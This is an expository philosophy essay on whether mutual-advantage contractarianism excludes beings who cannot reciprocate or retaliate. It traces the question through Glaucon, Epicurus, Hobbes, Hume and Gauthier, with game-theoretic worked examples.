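# Contractarian exclusion of those who cannot reciprocate or retaliate

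## What is mutual-advantage contractarianism, and whom does it leave out?

Mutual-advantage contractarianism is a theory about where moral rules get their authority. It holds that the moral rules are those that self-interested people would each gain by accepting and keeping. On this view, a ban on theft binds a farmer because she does better when everyone, herself included, leaves other people's crops alone than when nobody does. The theory descends from the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, and David Gauthier gave it its most developed modern form in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Many writers call its account of justice "justice as mutual advantage".

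The theory treats moral rules as terms on which people trade help for help and restraint for restraint, so it seems to have the unwelcome consequence of excluding any being that can offer neither. The standard examples are severely disabled people, animals and future generations.

### The idea of a moral contract

Social contract theories justify rules by agreement itself, whereas other theories appeal to some independent truth about what is right, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*. The philosopher imagines a set of choosers with certain beliefs and motives, puts them in a specified situation and asks which rules they would agree on. The result gives real people a reason to follow those rules only to the extent that they share the choosers' reasons.

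Few contractarians now think of the agreement as a historical event. The Scottish philosopher David Hume objected in the eighteenth century that people are not bound by their ancestors' consent. But a hypothetical agreement is open to the objection that it is no agreement at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that some contractarians respond by treating the contract as a thought experiment for finding out what rationality requires of people who could all gain by cooperating.

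The imagined parties care about their own interests and, in the strict versions, not at all about one another's. Contractarians assume this because they want to show that morality would be rational even for someone with no concern for others, not because they think real people are like this. Such parties have two motives for accepting rules, which are fear of being harmed by others and hope of benefiting from their help.

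Each party compares any proposed rule with the no-agreement baseline, which is what she would have without an agreement. Hobbes pictured this baseline as close to a war of all against all; other theorists start from a milder one. The cooperative surplus is what cooperation yields beyond the sum of the parties' baselines. Suppose two farmers bring in 10 sacks of grain each when they work alone and 26 in total when they work together. They bargain over how to divide the surplus of 6 sacks, and neither will accept a total share of less than 10.

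Contractarianism is closely related to contractualism, which descends from Immanuel Kant and whose best-known proponents are John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. Contractualists hold that rules must be justifiable to each person as an equal, whatever that person's power. The parties to a contractualist agreement therefore start with a moral commitment, or the theorist builds one into their situation, for instance by hiding from them who they will turn out to be. Contractarians cannot do this, because they aim to derive morality from reasons that are not yet moral. If they assumed fairness at the start, the agreement would no longer explain where fairness comes from. Without that assumption, however, unequal power at the start may show up in the result, an outcome Rawls described as "to each according to his threat advantage".

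### Why self-interested people need rules

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard illustration of the problem that moral rules solve. In Edna Ullmann-Margalit's version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), two soldiers man mortars at a mountain pass as the enemy advances. If both stay, they stop the enemy but will very probably be injured. If both flee, the enemy breaks through and captures them. If only one flees, he escapes unharmed and the other dies. In the table, the first number in each cell is Soldier 1's payoff and the second is Soldier 2's, with higher numbers for outcomes that the soldier prefers.

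| | Soldier 2 stays | Soldier 2 flees |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldier 1 stays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Soldier 1 flees** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Soldier 2 stays, Soldier 1 gets 3 by fleeing and 2 by staying. If Soldier 2 flees, Soldier 1 gets 1 by fleeing and 0 by staying. So Soldier 1 does better by fleeing whatever Soldier 2 does. Soldier 2 reasons the same way, so both flee and each gets 1. If both kept a rule of staying at their posts, each would get 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that this feature of the game led Gauthier and others to think we can learn something important about morality from it.

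The only Nash equilibrium here is for both soldiers to flee. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only her own. Both soldiers would be better off if both stayed, but that outcome is unstable because each would do even better by fleeing while the other stayed.

Repetition changes this, because players who expect to meet again can reward cooperation and punish cheating in later rounds. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied which strategies do well in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. He found that it pays to begin by cooperating and to stop, at least for a while, with anyone who takes advantage. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson later showed that not everybody has to punish, provided that enough people do. Their work also shows that, with enough punishers, almost any norm can become stable, whether it requires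 people to feed the helpless or to abandon them. So even if a protective rule is a possible equilibrium, it does not follow that self-interested people would choose it.

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that each person prefers to follow given that the others follow it, where other patterns were possible. Driving on the right is the standard example. The modern analysis comes from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which built on Hume and which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still treats as arguably the received view. Hume's example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), was two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without promising each other anything. The economist Robert Sugden points out in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (2019) that a Humean convention must also be a pattern that everyone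 prefers to having no rule at all. This extra condition makes a convention resemble an agreement, so a contractarian can speak of rules that developed by trial and error instead of imagining that people signed a contract.

Two simple games show how a weak position affects a player. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must take what is given, so a purely self-interested divider keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other may reject it, leaving both with nothing. The power to reject gives the proposer a reason to offer something. That reason is weak in a single round, because a self-interested responder would take a penny over nothing, but it grows stronger if the two will meet again and the responder can make a habit of refusing bad offers. The recipient in the dictator game cannot give the divider such a reason, however often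 she plays, unless a third person acts for her.

### Moral standing and powerlessness

To have moral standing is to be owed duties, not just to be affected by duties owed to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* illustrates the difference with Kant's remarks on animals. On one reading, Kant opposed cruelty to animals because it might train people to be cruel to other people. On that reading, a man who beats his dog acts wrongly but does not wrong the dog.

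Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, distinguishes the benefits of justice from the standing to demand them. The difference matters because a theory might secure decent treatment for someone without giving her that standing. He observes that some critics would remain dissatisfied if disabled people received a share of resources by accident, or because it was owed to their relatives.

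A powerless party, whom much of the literature calls "the vulnerable", can neither benefit nor harm the others enough to change what they do. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, distinguishes two kinds of vulnerability that this definition combines. Someone may be unable to add resources, for example by harvesting, building, teaching or nursing. Or she may be unable to pose a threat or even a nuisance, so that others gain nothing from her restraint. Eriksson illustrates valuable restraint with two musicians who disturb each other when they practise at the same time. Each contributes by keeping quiet while the other plays. A neighbour without an instrument cannot contribute in this way, because she would not have disturbed them anyway.

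The exclusion applies to people who can neither benefit nor harm others, since either power can be enough to earn a place in the agreement. A gang that produces nothing can still be dangerous enough that others gain by making peace with it, and a frail old woman who could not hurt anybody may know where to find water.

Exclusion does not require total incapacity either. As Eriksson stresses, most people who count as vulnerable can do something; their exclusion depends on whether including them leaves the others better or worse off. Suppose ten people produce a surplus of 100 units and take 10 each. An eleventh person would add 4 units but needs 6 to live. If all eleven share the 104 units equally, each gets about 9.5, so each of the original ten loses roughly half a unit. If the newcomer takes only the 6 units she needs, the ten are left with 98, which is 2 fewer than before. They break even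 if she takes 4, but she cannot live on that. She is a contributor by any ordinary standard, yet ten self-interested people have no reason to admit her on terms she could survive.

Who passes the test also depends on the period it covers. A sleeping man can neither help nor threaten anyone, but he will be able to when he wakes, and Van Schoelandt remarks that hardly any society suspends people's claims to justice every night. Eriksson expects self-interested people to include most children and the temporarily ill for similar reasons. But Peter Vallentyne, whom Van Schoelandt quotes, lists children among those Gauthier leaves out, along with animals, severely disabled people and members of future generations. The hardest person to include is someone with a permanent and severe disability that everyone can recognise from birth, because others have nothing to gain from bargaining with her at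 any point in her life.

### The exclusion argument

The reasoning that leads from the theory to the exclusion has three premises.

1. A moral rule binds people toward someone only if each of those whom it binds gains by it.
2. What they gain by being bound toward someone comes from that individual's own help or restraint.
3. Some beings can offer neither help nor restraint worth the cost of including them.
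4. Therefore no moral rule binds anyone toward those beings.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but each premise is harder to accept on inspection than at first sight. The "gains" in premise 1 must be measured against something. With the eleventh person included, the ten people in the invented case get about 9.5 units of surplus, compared with none if there is no agreement. They do worse only than they would under an agreement among themselves. A rule that includes her therefore passes the test if gains are measured against no agreement, but fails if they are measured against the best deal available to the ten. Eriksson insists on the stricter comparison, arguing that rational egoists who could do better by leaving someone out would do so.

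Premise 2 is a more substantial assumption than it looks. Contractarians have often assumed the Contribution Requirement, the rule that only those who add to the cooperative surplus may claim a share of it. This rule does not follow from refusing to reward cheats, though it can seem to, because cheats could have contributed and chose not to, while powerless people never had that choice. A practice of cutting off people who break the rules therefore leaves open what happens to those who can neither keep nor break them. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf drew attention to this gap, and his version of the theory drops the Contribution Requirement.

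Replies to the argument differ in which premise they deny. The most optimistic deny premise 3, at least for human beings. Lawrence Becker argued in 2005 that many disabled people already contribute, or would with rehabilitation or a better-arranged workplace, so others gain by including them. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis added that people who depend on carers help build trust, which benefits everyone.

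Others dispute premise 2 rather than premise 3, by finding a source of gain other than the powerless party herself. For those who cannot be rehabilitated, Becker proposes a social insurance scheme, from which each person gains cover against her own bad luck. Vanderschraaf describes a practice in which people share with the helpless because third parties punish anyone who does not, first in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011) and at greater length in his book *Strategic Justice* (2019). Andrew Cohen appeals to affection. Suppose Bob will cooperate with Jane only if she accepts duties toward his dog. Jane gains from Bob's cooperation, and the dog acquires secondary moral standing, which a being has only because parties to the agreement care about it and insist on its protection.

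Premise 1 is the core of the theory. Contractualists reject it entirely because they think a rule can bind the strong in how they treat the weak even if the strong gain nothing from it. Critics such as Martha Nussbaum reject it because of the conclusion it leads to. Their Vulnerability Objection is that a theory which denies powerless parties the benefits of justice is not a theory of justice. Sugden defends the Humean tradition by narrowing the premise. On his reading, mutual gain explains the rules of property and promising, which Hume called justice, while duties of humanity, such as a father's care for his children, come from sympathy and can be just as strict. Hume himself likewise held that we would owe gentle treatment, but not justice, to an imagined species too weak to make us feel its resentment.

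## Did Hobbes and Hume hold that the powerless are owed no justice?

Hobbes and Hume both thought that people need justice because they are roughly equal in power, and each accepted that justice would not restrain someone with overwhelming power over others. But Hume thought the strong would still have duties of humanity toward the weak, while Hobbes left the weak to depend mostly on pity and on the laws of whatever state they lived in. Both were developing an idea already about two thousand years old.

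### Glaucon and Epicurus

In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, a character called Glaucon sets out a theory of where justice comes from. People would most like to wrong others and get away with it, and would least like to suffer injustice "without the power of retaliation", in the translation reprinted in *Plato on Justice*. Justice is a compromise in which people who cannot secure the first and avoid the second agree not to wrong one another.

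Glaucon adds that nobody who could wrong others safely would enter such an agreement. In his example, a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible, then seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne (*Plato in Twelve Volumes*, trans. Paul Shorey, 1930). The king is as strong as before, but he is powerless against the shepherd because he cannot retaliate against someone he cannot see. In this theory, therefore, whether someone is powerless depends on whom they are dealing with.

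Glaucon does not discuss people who can only suffer wrong, but his theory implies that others gain nothing by including them in the agreement, because they have no wrongdoing to give up in exchange.

Glaucon says he does not believe the theory and wants Socrates to refute it. Socrates rejects it, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Contract Theory* explains that most of the dialogue tries to show that justice is worth having for its own sake. Epicurus, who taught in Athens some decades after Plato's death, did believe a similar theory. In his *Principal Doctrines* he denies that there is any absolute justice apart from agreements not to harm or be harmed. He concludes that neither justice nor injustice exists for animals that cannot make such agreements, or for tribes that could not or would not make them.

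The scope of this conclusion depends on the translation. Another translation of the *Principal Doctrines* denies that there is justice "among those beasts", which seems to be about how animals treat one another. Peter Saint-Andre's version of Doctrine 32 has "with regard to those animals", which could also cover how people treat animals.

On either translation, Epicurus's test is whether a creature can make an agreement, whereas Glaucon's is whether it can hit back. A bull therefore fails Epicurus's test even though it could kill a farmer, while a frail old man passes if he can talk. Nor does Epicurus recommend attacking whatever fails. He says the person who best deals with outside threats makes one family of all the creatures he can and keeps away from those with whom he can have no friendly dealings.

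### Hobbes and the equality of power

Hobbes starts his argument from equality of power. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he claims that the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others. This equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies, and each has reason to strike first. Without a common power to restrain them, they live in a state of war, in which everyone has a right to everything and nothing is unjust.

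People escape this condition by giving up some of their liberty, provided that others do the same. Each gives up only as much as he thinks necessary for peace and his own defence. Hobbes defines injustice as breaking a covenant, which is an agreement that at least one side has yet to carry out. Covenants that rest on trust become reliable only when a ruler is strong enough to enforce them.

The argument works differently if one of the parties poses no danger. Suppose that nine people live in a valley with a tenth who cannot fight, plot, or help anyone who does. The nine have reason to make peace with one another, but they are already safe from the tenth, so the argument gives them no reason to stop taking her food.

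Hobbes never directly considers what the powerless are owed, and his premise of equality makes them seem rarer than they are. The premise does cover many people we would call weak, since a small man with friends is dangerous. Hobbes also rejected Aristotle's view that some people are masters by nature, and he blamed existing inequality on civil laws. He assumed that hardly any adult was weak enough for the question to arise, and he did not set out to exclude those who were.

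### Beasts, children and irresistible power

Hobbes's remarks about those who plainly are not equals are scattered through the book. He holds that covenants with animals are impossible, because animals do not understand speech and so can neither accept a right nor transfer one. As in Epicurus, the reason is that they lack language, not strength. Since Hobbes thinks all injustice is breach of covenant, it follows that nobody can treat an animal unjustly.

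Children are a harder case for Hobbes. In chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical* (Standard Ebooks), he holds that an infant in the state of nature is in the power of its mother, who may raise or abandon it. Whoever keeps the child alive gains dominion over it, because Hobbes presumes that everyone promises obedience to the person who can save or destroy him. He treats conquest the same way. People submit to a conqueror for fear of death, and Hobbes insists that promises made out of such fear are binding. So a weak party can have an agreement with a strong one, but she may have to promise complete obedience in exchange for her life.

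In chapter 26, however, Hobbes writes that civil law does not bind children, "natural fools" or madmen any more than it binds animals, because they never had the power to make a covenant. The infant's promise in chapter 20 is therefore a fiction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes instead explains adults' care for infants by self-interest, since a child will feel strongly obliged to whoever saved her. That reason does not apply to a child who will never be able to repay anyone.

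In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes allows a guardian inside a state to act for people who lack the use of reason, much as an overseer can represent a hospital or a bridge. But the guardian gets his authority from whoever has the right to govern the child or madman, and that right does not exist before there is a state.

An example in chapter 15 shows how little this arrangement gives the ward. A master orders his servant to pay money to a stranger, and the servant fails to do it. The stranger suffers the loss, but Hobbes says the injury is to the master, because the servant had made a covenant with him, not with the stranger. By the same reasoning, a guardian who starves his ward damages her, but the injustice is to the authority that appointed him. In the terms of the previous section, his duty concerns the ward, but he owes it to that authority and not to her.

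Hobbes comes closest to stating the general principle when he writes about God. In chapter 31 he derives God's right to rule from irresistible power rather than from our gratitude for being created. He explains that people set up governments by agreement because none of them had enough power to rule the rest by force. A man with irresistible power would have had no reason to give up his natural right to rule as he saw fit. Glaucon had made the same point when he said that a man strong enough to do wrong safely would have no reason to enter the agreement.

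### Do Hobbes's laws of nature soften the result?

Hobbes's laws of nature are rules for staying alive that people can discover by reason, and several sound much kinder than the argument so far. The one that seems most likely to protect the powerless is mutual accommodation. Hobbes says that people should cast out a man who clings to things that are superfluous to him and necessary to others, as builders throw away a stone too irregular to fit. He bases this apparent duty of the rich toward the needy on the risk of war. He argues that everyone will do whatever he can to get what he needs to survive, so a man who withholds his surplus is to blame for the war that follows. If the needy person cannot fight, no war follows and Hobbes's reason for the duty disappears.

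Hobbes's rule of equality has the same limit. He tells people to acknowledge one another as equals even if nature has made them unequal, because people who think themselves equal will refuse to make peace on any other terms. The rule therefore protects someone who is weaker than he believes, as long as his refusal would still cause trouble, but not someone whose refusal nobody would notice. Hobbes also bases equity, which requires judges to treat the parties equally, on the danger of war, since people who expect biased judgments will settle their quarrels by force.

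The ban on cruelty goes a little further. Hobbes condemns punishment that aims at no future good, first because pointless harm tends to start wars, and second because taking glory in another's suffering serves no purpose and is therefore contrary to reason. The second reason applies even if the victim is helpless. However, it forbids only useless cruelty, so it would not stop the nine people in the valley from taking the tenth person's food to eat.

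A defender of Hobbes could also point to his summary of the laws of nature, "do not do to another what you would not want done to yourself", which doesn't mention threats. But Hobbes offers this summary for people too busy to follow how he derives the laws, and he derives each of them as a means to peace.

Hobbes's answer to the "fool", who asks why he should keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit him, does help some weak people. Hobbes replies that a man who openly breaks covenants cannot expect others to accept him into any society they form for their defence. This gives a strong man a reason to keep a promise even to someone who cannot punish him, if others would find out that he broke it, but it gives him no reason to make the promise.

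Most of the help that the weak can hope for in Hobbes is therefore not a matter of justice. He recognises free gifts, which people make to win friends or a good reputation, or to relieve the pain of compassion. In chapter 30 he says that the state should support people whom accidents have left unable to work, rather than leave them to private charity. A Hobbesian ruler might have good reasons of his own to provide this protection, but he has made no covenant with his subjects, so he does them no injustice if he fails to provide it.

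### Hume's weak creatures

Hume discusses the powerless more directly in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). To argue that public utility is the only source of justice, he imagines circumstances in which justice would be useless and asks whether it would still bind anyone. If nature supplied everything without limit, nobody would bother with property. If people cared about their neighbours as much as about themselves, they would not need promises. After a shipwreck, survivors may seize whatever will keep them alive, whoever owns it.

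He then supposes that a species of rational creatures lives among us but is so weak in body and mind that it can never make us feel its resentment, whatever we do to it. Hume concludes that "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but we would be under no restraint of justice toward them. They could own nothing against our will. He thinks our dealings with them would not count as society, because society requires some degree of equality.

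Hume's example is more precise than his predecessors'. His creatures have reason and might well understand a promise, so Epicurus and Hobbes could not exclude them for the reason they gave for excluding animals. The creatures can also feel resentment, but they have no way to make others suffer for provoking it.

Hume's creatures also seem able to do useful work, since he describes the relation as command on one side and obedience on the other. So being able to benefit others gives a creature a place in the agreement only if it can withhold the benefit. A creature that must obey every order can demand nothing for its work, however much it contributes, because it can't bargain by refusing to work and holding out.

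Hume calls justice toward the creatures "totally useless", but it would be extremely useful to them, since a rule that protected their homes and food might spare them great misery. If justice rests on public utility, Hume can ignore this benefit only by leaving the creatures out of the public, and he gives no reason for doing so except their weakness. A utilitarian who counted everyone's happiness would reach the opposite conclusion. Hume's reasoning holds up better as an explanation of how rules of justice come about. People begin to follow such rules when restraint benefits those who must exercise it, and here it would not benefit the strong.

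### Animals, native Americans and women

Hume says that humans plainly stand in this position toward animals, and he leaves it to others to decide how far animals can reason. His remarks about human beings are less settled. He writes, in the contemptuous language of his time, that Europeans' superiority over "barbarous Indians" tempted Europeans to imagine themselves in the same position toward these people, and that they then threw off every restraint of justice, and even of humanity.

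The word "imagine" suggests that Hume thought the Europeans were mistaken. But as Sugden points out, Hume says so little about the case that it is unclear how he would show that their conduct was unjust as well as inhumane. One answer that fits his theory is that the Europeans had the facts wrong. Native Americans could fight, trade and form alliances, so they were never in the position of the imaginary creatures. However, this answer makes the injustice depend on the balance of power. If the settlers later grew so strong that no resistance could trouble them, their conduct would no longer be unjust.

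In Hume's account, women escape the position of the creatures through another kind of power. He says that men in many nations have reduced women to something like slavery and denied them all property, and that men acting together are physically strong enough to do this anywhere. But women can commonly break up the men's alliance through charm and persuasion, and so come to share the rights of society. Since women gain these rights by winning over individual men, a group with no influence over any of the men would remain without them.

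The same reasoning explains how Hume thinks justice spreads. Its rules begin within a family, extend to a society of several families, and then extend to other societies once people find it useful to trade or otherwise deal with them. This process would never extend justice to the weak creatures.

### Justice and the laws of humanity

When Hume denies the creatures justice, he uses the word more narrowly than most people do today, to mean only the rules of property and promising. In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), in the section *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, he argues that we approve of justice only because of a human contrivance that meets our needs. His claim that we owe the creatures no justice therefore means that these rules do not cover them, and does not imply that we may torture them.

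Sympathy produces humanity directly, without any contrivance. Sugden's claim that the duties of humanity can be just as strict as those of justice depends on what Hume means by obligation. In the *Treatise*, being under an obligation just means being open to a certain kind of disapproval if one fails to act. Someone who sees a father neglect his child blames him at once. Blame for theft develops more slowly. Self-interested people first come to respect one another's possessions because each gains by it. Later, in a society large enough for cheating to be tempting, onlookers sympathise with the victims and begin to see cheating as wrong. On Sugden's reading, the two kinds of blame have equal force despite their different causes.

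He also doesn't think duties of humanity must be left to individual conscience. Hume wrote that a rich man has a moral obligation to give some of his surplus to people in need. British law at the time required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants out of local property taxes, and Sugden suggests Hume may have seen this as turning the obligation into law.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Hume left the powerless without moral protection. Vanderschraaf takes the passage on the weak creatures as evidence that the Vulnerability Objection applies to Hume's theory. Sugden answers that Hume was explaining why people feel bound by certain rules, not describing everything a decent society owes its members. He bases this reading on the *Treatise*, which he considers the deeper work, although he acknowledges that Hume asked readers to treat the later *Enquiries* as definitive.

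The reply is less convincing for the creatures themselves. Sugden's examples are children and the poor, who have relatives and neighbours to take their side, whereas anyone with the power to defend the creatures belongs to the group that profits from ruling them. Hume says that compassion is the only check on the masters, and his remark about the Europeans in America shows that he knew it could fail. He also says that people need justice partly because they naturally favour themselves and their friends. If sympathy is too partial to keep the peace between equals, it is unlikely to be enough for those who have nothing else to rely on. A duty can be strict in Sugden's sense, so that people deserve full blame for neglecting it, and still do little to change what they do.

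### What the powerless lose without justice

Even if every master were kind, the creatures would have no right to keep what they possessed, because Hume says that our permission would be their only title to it. Suppose one of them has built a house on a site her master wants, and he moves her to a warmer house nearby. He has treated her gently and she may be better off, so he has not violated the laws of humanity. If she were his equal, she could refuse to move or name her price, and taking the house without her consent would be wrong however good the replacement was.

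So she loses control over her own life, which good treatment does not replace. She also loses the standing to complain on her own behalf, which Van Schoelandt distinguishes from the benefits of justice. Sugden doubts that this matters. His Mutual Aid Game models workers who support one another when they are sick, and he imagines a group that extends this help to people who can never contribute. He does not see what anyone would gain from being told that the practice is a rule of justice once everyone follows it and feels bound by it.

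He may well be right about sick people who need money. The creature with the house needs more than her master's feeling of obligation, because that feeling is compatible with the move. A law could give her the right to refuse, as the parish system gave the poor a right to support, and the difference between humanity and justice would then matter much less to her. But her masters would have made that law out of kindness, and on Hume's account they could repeal it without injustice.

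## How does Gauthier's theory arrive at the exclusion?

In *Morals by Agreement*, the Canadian philosopher Gauthier tried to build a morality that does not depend on kindness, which Hume had relied on to protect his weak creatures from their masters. Gauthier wanted to show that rational people would accept moral constraints even if they cared nothing for one another, because they gain by cooperating. On this argument, they have no reason to accept constraints toward someone whose cooperation brings them nothing.

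Gauthier's theory excludes those with whom others would gain nothing by cooperating. Epicurus and Hobbes left out animals for a different reason, which was that animals cannot make agreements. Gauthier's agreement is purely hypothetical, so nobody has to speak or sign anything. Eggers, in *Applied ethics*, warns against thinking that contractarians of this kind leave out animals, small children or comatose patients merely because they cannot expressly consent. Gauthier has to explain why people would keep an agreement, what they may bring to the bargaining and how they would divide the gains, and powerless parties lose out at each point.

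### Why keep an agreement when cheating pays?

Repeated play can make cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma serve the players' interests, but Gauthier wanted a reason to cooperate that would hold even for people who meet only once. He suggested that they should choose a general disposition, and not only what to do on each occasion. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever serves her interests best at the time. A constrained maximizer keeps fair agreements, but only with those she expects to keep them too.

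The second disposition pays only if other people can detect it. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing. He then asks which disposition would bring a person more. Suppose that a player gets 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if neither does and 0 if the other player exploits her. The calculation needs three more quantities:

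- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one fails to see the danger, while the other sees an opportunity and exploits him.
- r is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

Both types can count on 1/3 when nobody cooperates. A constrained maximizer gains a further 1/3 each time he meets and recognises someone like himself, and loses 1/3 each time a straightforward maximizer exploits him. A straightforward maximizer gains 2/3 each time she exploits someone. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

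Constrained maximizer: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

Straightforward maximizer: 1/3 + 2rq/3

The first is larger when rp > q(1 + r), or equivalently when p/q > 1 + 1/r. If half the population are constrained maximizers, mutual recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation. If only a tenth are, it must be more than eleven times as likely. Even if nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, the ratio must be above two.

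Small changes in people's ability to judge character can reverse the result. When half the population are constrained maximizers and p is 0.8, a constrained maximizer expects about 0.43 and a straightforward one about 0.40 if q is 0.2. If q rises to 0.3, they expect about 0.42 and 0.43, so the straightforward maximizer does better. The philosopher Mintoff therefore describes Gauthier's case for cooperation as conditional on enough other people being disposed to cooperate and on people knowing enough about one another's dispositions.

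Many philosophers doubt that the argument works even between equals. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that it applies only to a single newcomer choosing a disposition in a population whose members follow fixed rules and make no rational choice themselves. Others question the step from disposition to action. A person may benefit from becoming someone who keeps agreements, but once the other side has done its part, that person still gains more by cheating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Moehler argues that Gauthier closes this gap by building morality into his account of practical reason, which a contractarian is not supposed to do.

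The powerless gain nothing from the argument even if it succeeds. The figure of 1 + 1/r depends on a cooperative payoff of 2/3, twice what people get without cooperation. If joint work were less productive and cooperation brought each player only 1/2, p/q would have to exceed 6 instead of 3 when half the population is constrained. As the cooperative payoff falls toward 1/3, the required ratio rises without limit. So if a partner has nothing to offer, people don't benefit from restraint toward her, however well they read character.

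A man can rob the helpless without frightening off better-placed partners, because people who can read his disposition can see whom he robs. If he cheats only those who could never have been useful to him, a useful partner has no reason to fear him. The translucency that makes it worthwhile to be honest with some people also lets him limit his honesty to them. The philosopher Peter Danielson, who later programmed agents to play such games, went further and argued that a rational player would exploit even a useful partner who cooperates no matter what anyone does to her.

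### Does the Lockean proviso protect everyone?

Gauthier also restricts what people may do to one another before they reach an agreement. He calls this restriction the Lockean proviso, after John Locke's condition that people who take land or goods from nature must leave enough for others. *Right Constraints?* (Lehning, 1990) explains that the proviso forbids a person to make others worse off unless she has to do so to avoid becoming worse off herself. I have made you worse off if you would have fared better in my absence.

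Gauthier distinguishes making someone worse off from failing to make her better off. If I push you into a river, I make you worse off than you would have been without me. If I find you drowning and walk on, I don't make you worse off, because you would have drowned anyway. The proviso forbids only the push. So it could protect a helpless person from attack but could never require anyone to feed her.

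This appears to be a general ban on robbery and enslavement, which would give the powerless some security. But Gauthier needs to give self-interested people a reason to accept it, and the reason he gives depends on what makes an agreement last. He illustrates this with a story in which masters keep their slaves at work by force, which is expensive. One master proposes that the masters give up force and the slaves go on serving them willingly, a bargain that would benefit everyone. But once the force is gone, the slaves have no reason to keep serving.

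Suppose a slave produces 10 units. Her master gives her 1 to live on and spends 4 on guards, which leaves him 5. He offers to dismiss the guards and pay her 3, so that he keeps 7 and each of them gains 2. But once the guards are gone, she can make 5 by farming a plot of her own, so she leaves. An agreement that she will keep voluntarily has to start from what she could have had without coercion, and the proviso sets this starting point.

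The master in this example needs an agreement only because he has to pay guards to keep the slave from leaving. If he could coerce the slave without paying anything, he would keep 9 and have no reason to bargain. Gauthier accepts this implication. He writes in his opening chapter that only beings whose powers are roughly equal or complement each other can expect cooperation to benefit them all. Among unequals, one side may gain most by coercing the other and "would have no reason to refrain". He says people benefit from horses but do not cooperate with them.

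Gauthier's proviso does not protect someone with whom nobody expects to cooperate. People follow it to make themselves acceptable as partners, so they have no reason to follow it toward those they do not want as partners. It may still be worth making peace with a dangerous person who produces nothing, but the proviso does not protect a person who can neither help nor harm.

Even if people did observe the proviso toward everyone, it would do least for those who depend most on others. A woman who cannot feed herself would die if she were alone, so a man who keeps her alive and takes her house has left her better off than she would have been in his absence. The proviso also permits some harms when the stronger party's gain does not depend on the victim. Suppose a tanner pollutes the water that a woman downstream drinks. He would pollute the river even if she did not exist, so having to stop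 would leave him worse off than he would be in her absence. He can therefore say that he must pollute to avoid worsening his own position.

### Dividing the gains

Once people have a starting point, they have to divide the cooperative surplus. Gauthier's rule for this is minimax relative concession. Each party first claims as much as she could get without pushing anyone else below the baseline. These claims usually add up to more than there is, so everyone has to give something up. A party's relative concession is the part of her possible gain that she gives up:

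relative concession = (maximum claim − what she receives) ÷ (maximum claim − her baseline)

The parties choose the division that makes the largest of these concessions as small as possible. Gauthier argues that someone has to make the largest concession, and a rational person will not accept a larger one if nobody would have to concede as much under a different division.

Suppose that A and B can produce 2 each alone and 10 together. The surplus is 6. A can claim at most 8, because B will not accept less than 2, and B can claim at most 8 for the same reason. If each gets 5, each gives up 3 out of a possible gain of 6, so both concessions are one half. If A gets 6 and B gets 4, A's concession falls to one third but B's rises to two thirds. The rule selects 5 each because the largest concession is then one half rather than two thirds. In simple cases like this one, the rule amounts to requiring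 everyone to make the same relative concession. *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* (2010) explains that this equivalence needs more assumptions than Gauthier originally thought.

D produces 1 unit alone, and her help adds nothing to what A and B produce. Together the three have 11 units, of which 6 are surplus. If D could claim the whole surplus as the others do, the rule would give each of them 2 units of it, so A and B would have 4 each and D would have 3. But Gauthier limits each person's claim to the surplus she helps to produce, because the others would rather exclude her than let her claim more. A and B can have 5 each without D, so they have no reason to accept 4. So D may claim none of the surplus and keeps her 1 unit.

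This limit, the Contribution Requirement, is what excludes D. The concession formula would have given her a share if she had been allowed to make a claim.

D's position changes as soon as she can add something. Suppose that A and B are both still needed to produce any surplus, so each may claim all of it, while D may claim only what her participation adds. If she adds 6, the surplus is 12. A and B claim 12 each and D claims 6, which makes 30 in total. There are only 12 units to share, so each party gets 40 per cent of her claim on top of her baseline. The same calculation for other contributions, rounded to two decimal places, gives these results:

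| D adds to the surplus | A receives | B receives | D receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 5.27 | 5.27 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 5.86 | 5.86 | 2.29 |
| 6 | 6.80 | 6.80 | 3.40 |

On this reading of Gauthier's limit, inclusion begins with the first unit that D adds, and A and B also gain from it. But D's share may be too small to live on. If she needs 3 units to survive, she has to add about 4.9 before her share reaches 3, although she is only 2 units short. A and B could let her keep more of what she adds and still do better than they would without her. The rule does not require this, because it depends on the size of each party's concession and not on what anyone needs.

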